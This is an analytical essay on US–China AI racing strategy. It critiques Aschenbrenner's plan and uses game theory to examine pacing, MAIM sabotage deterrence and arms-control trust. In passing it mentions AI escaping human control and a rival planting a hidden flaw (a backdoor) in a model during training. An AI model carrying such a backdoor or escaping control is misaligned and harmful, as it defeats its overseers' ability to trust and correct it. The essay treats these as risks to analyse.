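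A developer also has to recognise when to spend its lead on safety. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meant as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

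Competition makes this harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of the published assessment, saying that it was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. That concern may be justified, but withholding the evidence leaves the public knowing less about how close an intelligence explosion is.

### The calls for a slower pace

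On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Appealing to the government makes sense because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Two years earlier, his entente strategy had called for democracies to scale up quickly.

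Amodei did not change his mind about China. He wrote that if Anthropic and others refused to build AI, they could simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts Amodei's point that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds his claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how large a lead would matter and for how long, and why Americans should expect to control an AI so powerful that it outweighs factories, energy, allies and everything else that makes a country strong.

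Amodei's November essay proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause.

One such wait would fit within even the smallest recent estimate of the American lead, the 93 days by which China's best public model trailed in early December. A company that produced two such models a year would wait four to six months a year, which is about as long as several estimates of the gap. The United States would lose less of its lead than this suggests, because staff could keep working with older models and the country might rebuild its lead between waits. But it would keep its lead under the proposal only if the waits are fairly rare or the lead grows.

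Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the opposite view and agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. If a lead of weeks could decide everything, any delay would be hard to accept. But a lead that short would also leave no time to make superintelligence safe, which is largely why Aschenbrenner wanted the lead.

### Do American rivals use up the lead?

A careful American company has to worry about other American companies as well as China. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close in ability. Suppose Anthropic's nearest American competitor is a month behind and China is eight months behind. Anthropic could then pause for only a month before losing first place.

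If Anthropic stopped for longer, its American competitor would carry on and the United States would keep its lead over China. But the country would be no safer, because a different company would take the risk. Domestic competition can therefore prevent any company from using the national lead to work on safety, even if it doesn't shorten that lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result. With maximum enmity and public capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. With enmity of 0.5, it rises from 42% to 67%. The more teams there are, the closer the best two are likely to be. American companies probably feel less enmity towards one another than the two governments do, which should help, but they also compete for customers and investors.

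Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will make a mistake, and the careful ones cannot prevent a disaster if another builds a dangerous system. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that such a system is safe to build. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

A law that bound every American company would be a less drastic solution than Aschenbrenner's merger. The companies could then slow down together without losing ground to each other, for as long as their lead over China lasted.

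The companies might accept that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead, so Karpf has good reason to ask whether the industry should write its own rules.

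The government would have to write the rules instead, and it has shown little interest in doing so. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner simply assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal. They write that the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

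A later administration might think differently. But to use the lead for safety, a president who had persuaded Congress to spend trillions of dollars on beating China would have to tell voters that the United States would pause for six months while China caught up.

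## Would China accept a deal offered after it had lost?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes ending the race with a deal rather than an American conquest of China. The deal would come once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. China and other adversaries would give up building superintelligence and follow the coalition's safety rules, in return for noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

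He expects countries that know they cannot win to accept because they will have no other option. China might also find the terms attractive. The CCP would stay in power at home, which is probably what it wants most, and China would get new medicines and rapid growth without inventing the technology behind them.

The terms are vague on important points, though. Aschenbrenner does not say whether China would keep its nuclear weapons, or whether noninterference would cover Taiwan, which Beijing considers an internal affair. To enforce the ban on Chinese superintelligence, the coalition would have to inspect Chinese data centres or spy on them, which Beijing might well call interference.

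Rendall and colleagues complain that it is unclear how the deal would work. They read Aschenbrenner as assuming that China will not start a war to prevent an American victory, and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. That reading is slightly unfair, since he proposes to leave the Chinese government alone. But if China refused the offer, the coalition would have to either attack China or let it continue towards superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner does not say which he would choose.

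### What would hold the winner to its promise?

Countries usually keep their treaties partly because the other side can hurt them if they don't, by retaliating, cutting off trade or finding new allies. If a lead in superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, China would have no choice but to sign, and it could do none of this effectively if the United States later broke the deal. This creates a commitment problem. The United States would find it hard to make its promise believable, because it would later have the power to break it and perhaps a reason to.

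Chinese officials could point to some discouraging examples. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. The United States treated West Germany and Japan generously after 1945, but only once it had removed their governments.

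*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might make such a promise credible. A promise holds if

cost of breaking it > gain from breaking it

Superintelligence would give the United States more to gain and less to lose from breaking a promise to China. American voters might not punish a president for doing so, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

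The coalition could not prove its good intentions to China by making a large sacrifice. Normally a government can show that it means well by making a sacrifice that a hostile government would not make. But a hostile government on its way to a decisive advantage has even more to gain from avoiding a war in the meantime, so it would make the same sacrifice and break its promise after winning.

Intentions can also change, so a Chinese leader could trust the president who signed the deal and still doubt later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the American government has a 95% chance of keeping its word during each presidential term. The chance that it keeps its word for 20 years is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and for 40 years it is about 60%.

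*Demonstrating Restraint* cites the possibility that an American advantage would be temporary as a reason for some hope. China would then need the promise to last only until it caught up. But Aschenbrenner's deal forbids China to build superintelligence, the most obvious way to catch up, so his version of the promise would have to last indefinitely.

The United States might keep its word because attacking China would not be worth it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of IAPS distinguishes between being certain to win a war and being able to win it while losing almost nothing. If the United States were certain only of winning, it would still have to divert resources from a booming economy, lose trade, and perhaps risk a few cities if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Those weapons would make the American promise more believable, but they would also make it easier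 for China to reject the deal.

### Why wait for the offer?

A rival that expects to lose has the most reason to act while it can still change the result. Aschenbrenner admits this, writing that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He explains in a footnote that, for a limited time before the leader's lead becomes permanent, rivals could still gain by disabling its computing clusters. They would lose that opportunity once the leader had used superintelligence to build, for example, an impenetrable missile defence.

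A simple model shows what this does to his deal. Suppose that Beijing values a preserved balance of power at 100, an honoured deal at 60, American domination at 0 and a nuclear war at −200. If it tries to sabotage the American project, there is a 10% chance of nuclear war. If the sabotage fails without a war, the United States goes on to dominate China. The value of acting is then

100 × chance that sabotage works − 20

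and the value of waiting is 60 × the chance that the United States honours the deal. All of these numbers are invented, but they give the trust that China would need in order to wait:

| Chance that sabotage works | Value of acting | Chance of an honoured deal needed for China to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 50% |
| 35% | 15 | 25% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% |

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal after it had lost, when sabotage would be nearly hopeless and China would accept almost anything. That explains why China would sign. But the danger is greatest earlier, before anyone has offered China a deal, and he doesn't explain why China would let itself lose rather than attempt sabotage while it could still work.

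Two of his other recommendations, a six-month safety pause and strict secrecy, make this period more dangerous. During the pause, China would know that it was losing, and the American data centres would not yet have weapons designed by superintelligence to protect them. A pause that China could verify might calm it, but secrecy could lead China to overestimate the project's progress and attack too soon.

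Secrecy also causes trouble at the end of the race, because the deal depends on China recognising that it has lost. The United States would have to prove this, presumably by revealing some of what its AI or new weapons could do. Revealing it too early might provoke the attack that the deal was meant to prevent.

Russia would also have to show restraint. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, since it has no hope of competing in AI. It also has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner includes "other adversaries" in the offer but doesn't say what would persuade Russia to accept it.

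### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A losing country could act in many ways short of war. Delaney lists some of them in order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of new models.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables or damage power connections.
3. Assassinations of leading researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centres and power stations.
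5. Nuclear strikes, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States.

He thinks China would be much less likely to use the methods further down the list. Some sabotage might work even if China only claimed to have done it. For example, if China said it had hidden a flaw in an American model during training, the armed forces might no longer trust that model with weapons.

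Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats already amount to a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang had told President Trump less than two months earlier that America must win the AI war, but in the paper they warn against trying to win it outright. They argue that a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, by openly attacking its data centres, and that a sensible government, knowing this, would not make the bid.

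This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's plan, because in his scenario China waits without interfering until the Americans are ready to offer terms. Hendrycks and his co-authors see no reason why it would wait. They propose that the superpowers preserve their ability to disrupt each other's projects and use the resulting stalemate to agree on rules.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison fails, as they explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and there may be no single step at which China would decide the United States had gone too far. A government might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. Sabotage may also fail, or only delay the project, since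 the victim can rebuild.

The threat might not be believable either. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore run some risk of nuclear war even at the lowest step on Delaney's list, to prevent a danger it could not be sure was real.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these objections treat MAIM too much like nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so the victim must survive and know whom to punish. Sabotage can stop a project before it succeeds, even if nobody finds out who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also propose a fairly clear line, which is that a state should expect sabotage if it lets a huge fleet of AI systems develop the next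 generation without people. Governments could make that line clearer by talking to each other or by starting with mild attacks.

That line falls at the start of the intelligence explosion, well before an American victory would be clear. If China adopted it, China would attack before it received the offer.

David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the piece, wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Aschenbrenner expects about a year, so on his forecast China would have time to act.

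### How likely is a Chinese attack?

Delaney returned to the question in December 2025 with probability estimates. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He gave a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and his co-authors predict.

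Multiplying the same numbers gives about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Delaney offers these as rough personal judgements, and the steps are not really independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to fight. Even so, a one in six chance of that confrontation would be a very large risk for a strategy meant to make the world safer.

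Burdette and Demelash, researchers at RAND, are less worried about a preventive attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the conditions that make one more or less likely, whether by a leader that wants to secure its advantage or by a rival that wants to deny it. *Demonstrating Restraint* places their estimate of the danger at the low end of the debate.

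Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND research, in *Import AI 430*, that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He thinks this creates a dilemma for AI experts, because explaining the technology to governments could frighten them into attacking, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Aschenbrenner wrote his essay to persuade officials that superintelligence is near and decisive. If he also persuaded officials in Beijing, they would have more reason to attack before the United States won.

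Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that China would go to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction until very late. It is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power to stop it from training a computer program, which seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and China might take a similar risk if it could see that American AI had entered an intelligence explosion.

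In 1963 the Kennedy administration studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites before it could build a bomb, and sounded out Moscow about acting together. Soviet leaders were not interested, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb the next month. The United States held back from attacking a poor country that had no nuclear weapons, so China seems unlikely to launch missiles at a nuclear-armed United States unless Chinese leaders become convinced that their government's survival is at stake.

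Covert sabotage is different because governments already break into each other's networks, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing such attacks is part of a cyber command's ordinary work. A Chinese attempt to corrupt an American training run seems quite likely if the Party comes to share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence. The greater danger may come after the attempt fails, when China has less time and only the more violent options left.

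China could also try to overtake the United States by abandoning caution. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a warning about a "suicide region", in which both governments know that their AI is unsafe but fear the other side's success more. A country in that position might switch on an unfinished system first. The American lead would then have given the United States time to work on safety but made the Chinese project more dangerous.

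### Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's best AI chips, which gives China a target much closer than Tennessee. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. He expects AGI in about 2027, and notes that many observers expected China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by that year. China could be ready and still decide not to invade, but he sees a real chance that the last stage of the race will happen during a world war.

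A blockade of Taiwan would reduce the United States' supply of the best chips more than China's, because export controls already keep China from buying them. But it would work slowly, because it would mainly stop the United States from adding more chips. If American computing power had been doubling every nine months and all the new chips came from Taiwan, then nine months into a blockade the United States would have half the computing power it would otherwise have had.

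If China wanted to stop an American victory by moving against Taiwan, it would have to act early, perhaps a year or more before the intelligence explosion. That would be long before the United States could prove it was winning, let alone offer terms. A war would also badly hurt China's economy by disrupting the sea trade it depends on.

A war over Taiwan might destroy the plan even if it started for reasons unrelated to AI. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make an ordinary crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Delaney adds that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once it was fighting China.

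### The nuclear precedent

Aschenbrenner says that offering help with peaceful technology in return for nonproliferation, with American military power behind the bargain, is "the path we took with nukes" and the only path shown to work. This fairly describes how the United States dealt with many smaller countries, but not how it dealt with its main rival, the Soviet Union.

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up, but only after a system of international control was working. Under that system, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous nuclear plants, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating.

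The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, and then work out the controls. Each side was asking the other to disarm or open up first and trust it in the meantime. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks, and Stalin's bomb programme continued throughout. In December a UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

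The American monopoly did not make the Soviet Union more obliging elsewhere, either. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s was much weaker than the one he has in mind. In the summer of 1946 the United States had about nine bombs, which could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Europe. Superintelligence might let the leader find and shut down a rival's secret projects. This is a reasonable answer, and the failure of the Baruch Plan does not prove that China would reject an offer from a far stronger United States. But the answer makes his plan depend on superintelligence being unlike the bomb, so he cannot also cite the bomb as proof that the plan works.

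In the 1940s, a few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons. The American government did not do it, which gives him some encouragement that a country can hold a great advantage and still leave its rival alone. But the Americans also had a practical reason for restraint, because they risked a long war in Europe, and a decisive advantage would remove that risk.

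The bargain that worked came later. When President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb. By the time countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, France and China had it too. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and the Soviets particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. The five that had already tested them could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

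China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty would let China keep its own superintelligence while countries such as Brazil and Indonesia agreed to go without, whereas under Aschenbrenner's deal China would be the one agreeing to go without. The nuclear treaty is therefore a better model for what the United States and China might do together after both had superintelligence than for the deal Aschenbrenner proposes.

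The record on sharing peaceful benefits is mixed as well. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and there are still only nine. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, using heavy water from the United States. AI would be even harder to share safely, since a system that can design medicines may also help design weapons. The coalition could restrict China to using such systems through American data centres and monitor what it did with them. But the United States could then switch off the service, so China would have to trust the winner for its share of the benefits too.

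### Could the coalition make a better offer?

Four months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Cankaya and Krys (2024) proposed in *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing* that rivals share the benefits of the most capable AI systems and even some of the power over them. They reject his assumption that superintelligence will inevitably be a weapon that makes one country untouchable. The offer of power is their most important change, because a beaten China would otherwise have to rely on American goodwill for its benefits. With some control over the system, it could object if that goodwill ended.

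In the model above, Beijing needs less trust in the United States to accept a better deal. Even if sabotage had an even chance of success, raising the deal's value to Beijing from 60 to 80 would lower the chance of the United States honouring it that Beijing needs in order to wait from 50% to 37.5%. Sharing benefits early would help too. If American companies gave Chinese hospitals access to new medical models for several years, Beijing would have a record of kept promises to judge by. It would still have to allow for the chance that the United States was behaving well only until it won.

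Methods for controlling AI may be the easiest thing to share, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to fire a nuclear weapon without authorization.

*Demonstrating Restraint* looks for guarantees that would still bind the United States after it had won. One idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked China. To avoid losing them, the United States would have to seize the chips and defeat China at the same moment, which is harder than doing either alone. But losing the chips might seem trivial to a country that superintelligence had made enormously rich, and the arrangement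 conflicts with Aschenbrenner's insistence on building the clusters in the United States.

The United States could also train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and China would have to verify both that the known models had this training and that no secret models lacked it. The rule would have to pass from each generation of AI to the next. Making it impossible to remove might also make it harder to correct an AI that turned out to have the wrong goals.

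Another proposal, which dates back to the engineer Eric Drexler in 1987, is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Congress could more simply and quickly require its own approval for a first strike. It would need to word the law carefully, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI might meet neither condition.

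None of these measures would satisfy a Chinese government that was certain the United States wanted to destroy it and would soon be able to. If Beijing was unsure, they could still prevent a war, because they would only have to make waiting look better than attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* takes a similar view and recommends that the two countries practice mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening to attack each other's projects.

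This reassurance works best while China can still respond to a broken promise. An early offer would have to be more generous than the one Aschenbrenner imagines, because China would still have other choices, and any real share of power would reduce the American lead. But the United States could at least state its terms publicly now, including that an American victory would not mean the end of the Chinese government. Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians might portray even negotiation as weakness or giving in to blackmail.

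## Could the two countries agree to hold back before either has won?

Under an agreement made before either country has won, each could restart its own project if the other cheated, so the agreement would not depend on a winner's goodwill. Aschenbrenner still rejects the idea in *Situational Awareness*, arguing that "breakout", a secret rush to build the forbidden capability, would be too easy, at least in the period when superintelligence first becomes possible. Each government would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to be tempted too.

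He adds that climate treaties have gone badly even though they address a much easier problem, but the comparison supports his case less than he suggests. Nearly 200 countries emit greenhouse gases, and each gains if the others cut back and it does not. Only the United States and China are near the frontier of AI, and both would suffer if either lost control of a superintelligence. However, cheating on an AI agreement would be more dangerous than cheating on a climate treaty, because six months of secret work could let one country overpower the rest.

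### Missiles in the 1980s and battleships in the 1920s

Aschenbrenner does not claim that all arms control fails. In a footnote, he contrasts the nuclear agreements of the late Cold War, which left both sides heavily armed, with agreements that cut weapons to very low levels or tried to limit a fast-changing technology.

The Nation (2026) recounts that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 banning a whole class of nuclear missiles, and that the first START treaty cut long-range weapons in 1991. Both countries still had thousands of warheads. Hiding 100 extra warheads adds 1% to the cheater's arsenal when each side has 10,000, but if both have promised to keep none, it makes the cheater the only nuclear power of the two if the other side complies.

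The end of the 1987 treaty supports his point. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. The missile was useful to Russia, but it could not disarm the United States.

His example of an unstable agreement is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, with smaller limits for France and Italy. He cites a paper that lists the treaty among cases where disarmament made the world less stable.

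The record looks more mixed than that. The treaty largely stopped the race in battleships for about 14 years. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Japan eventually left openly, giving two years' notice in December 1934. It began building its giant battleship *Yamato* in 1937, after the limits had lapsed, and took four years to finish it.

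The cruiser race is a warning for anyone drafting an AI treaty, since limits on large training runs would push effort into better algorithms and smaller sites. An AI treaty would also give less warning than the naval one did. A country that already owned the data centres would not need four years to build them. If both sides work equally fast, then

cheater's lead = time before the other side notices + time it needs to restart

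If American intelligence took four months to notice that China was cheating and American companies took another month to restart, China would gain five months. That could be fatal if a lead of months is decisive, but tolerable if a decisive lead takes two years. If Fearon is right that even a long lead cannot disarm a nuclear power, successful cheating would give China an advantage but not a decisive one. The strength of Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty therefore depends on his first premise.

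A secret American restart should worry Beijing much more than a secret Chinese one should worry Washington. If progress were proportional to computing power, five months of secret work on China's smaller stock of chips would amount to about three weeks of American work. China gets more out of its chips than this suggests, but it would also start from behind. China would therefore probably need stronger guarantees than the United States would.

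### When does holding back pay?

Whether a government would want to cheat depends on how it values four outcomes. Game theorists usually write them as R if both countries hold back, T if a country races alone, P if both race, and S if a country holds back alone:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R | S |
| Race | T | P |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country prefers racing alone to both holding back (T > R), and prefers both racing to holding back alone (P > S). Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, even though both would prefer that neither did (R > P). Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout has this structure.

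A trust dilemma differs in one respect, which is that R is greater than T. Each country would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only for fear that the other is racing. Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Holding back is better when

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The numerator is what a country loses by being the only one to hold back, and R − T is what it loses by racing when it did not need to.

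The danger of losing control can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 12 to a government, a treaty under which both sides hold back is worth 10, and losing control is worth 0. If the chance of losing control is p, racing alone is worth 12 × (1 − p), which falls below 10 once p exceeds about 17%. A government that puts the risk at 10% would break the treaty, while one that puts it at 20% would keep it if it were sure the other side would too.

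But it can never be certain. To work out how much trust it needs, suppose also that losing to a rival who keeps control is worth 2, that each country has an even chance of winning if both race, and that racing is more dangerous when both countries do it than when only one does. All of these figures are invented.

| Risk of losing control if one races | Risk if both race | T | P | S | Trust needed to hold back |
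|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | Racing always pays |
| 20% | 35% | 9.6 | 4.55 | 1.6 | 88% |
| 30% | 50% | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| 50% | 70% | 6 | 2.1 | 1 | 22% |

An agreement would therefore still be hard to reach at a risk just above one in six. At a risk of 20%, a government would have to be 88% confident that its rival was keeping its word, which would be difficult for Washington and Beijing. At a risk of 50%, even a poor inspection system would provide enough confidence.

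### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it extremely dangerous. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They conclude that, under these assumptions, the project might start a war, escape human control, or give whoever runs it enough power to end American democracy.

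Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be very hard with so large a project. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the American lead too small to spend on safety. Successful Chinese spying would let China keep pace, while keeping the spies out would give China more reason to attack. They also cite war games by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting.

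Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they argue that the speed needed for a decisive lead also makes AI harder to control. They add that control methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one.

They therefore model the contest as a trust dilemma with these payoffs, the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
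| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read the other way, it would reward a country for holding back alone, which contradicts their text.)

Suppose a country's payoff is 10 if both countries hold back (R), 2 if it alone races (T), 1 if both race (P) and 0 if it alone holds back (S). It should then hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other country will hold back too. With these payoffs, Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

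This result depends mostly on the assumed values, however. Racing alone is valued at only a fifth as much as mutual restraint, which implies that winning the race usually ends in disaster. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is probably solvable, and would put the value of racing alone (T) much higher. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if governments only mildly prefer restraint. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium in that case, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it alone. But with a mild preference, each side must be nearly certain that the other will hold back, so the practical difference from a prisoner's dilemma nearly disappears.

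The payoffs are also the same for both countries, even though one of the three dangers affects them differently. An American government loyal to the constitution would see the end of checks and balances as a terrible loss. The CCP already governs without them, and its leaders might see greater control at home as a benefit of winning. So might an American president who wanted to stay in office. Decision-makers who expect to hold the power themselves may put T well above its value to their country.

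One example shows how demanding verification could become. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Going ahead carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20%, so the United States goes ahead. Verification would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10% to make holding back the safer choice.

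For such a government to hold back, inspections would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Progress on alignment makes a race less deadly, but it also makes a treaty harder to keep. If researchers reduced the risk of losing control to 2%, inspections would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 2%.

### RAND's version of the game

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a condition for each game the two countries might be playing, without assuming which one it is.

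Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The first country receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because AGI will spread. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of coming first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

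Accelerating while the other country stays careful raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain from this is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the cost is c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, Abraham and colleagues' name for the trust dilemma, if c is larger.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. If the countries are otherwise evenly matched, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared cost of accelerating is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 30, both would prefer to stay careful together.

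Putting their payoffs into the formula for trust gives a simple result:

trust needed = gain from accelerating / shared cost

With a gain of 24 and a cost of 30, each country has to be 80% confident that the other will hold back. If the cost is 48, 50% is enough, and if it is 240, 10% is enough. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs correspond to a cost nine times the gain. The two papers describe much the same game and differ mainly in their estimates of the danger relative to the prize.

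Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with repeated rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries benefit from ordinary AI until it does. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. That threat can sustain an agreement even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the gain is still 24 and the shared cost is 10, so that racing would be the better choice in a single round. Suppose also that in any round without AGI, each country earns 5 if both are careful and 3 if both race, while a country that races alone earns 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 and breaking it about 82. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it 66.5, so the agreement collapses.

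The threat of retaliation works only if there is likely to be time to retaliate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a defender of racing who says there would not be, because nobody can start building their own superintelligence once a rival's is already attacking. This is a good reason to negotiate early, since an agreement that would hold when AGI seems ten rounds away may fail when it seems two rounds away, even if nobody's values have changed.

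In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends RAND's work by allowing for dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, that accumulate over time. He finds that these accumulating dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

### Which game are they playing?

RAND's model treats the shared cost as independent of the prize, and RAND lists this as a limitation. Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the shared cost rises with the prize, because an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. They are surely right about how bad a loss of control would be, but its likelihood depends on alignment research and can't be worked out from game theory.

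Restraint also means something different in each paper. For Katzke and Futerman, it means that neither country builds superintelligence and the existing balance of power survives. In RAND's model, somebody always builds AGI, and restraint means only that both countries develop it carefully. A country could then keep the agreement and still come second. If coming second meant living at a rival's mercy, as Aschenbrenner fears, careful development alone would not make either country safe from the other.

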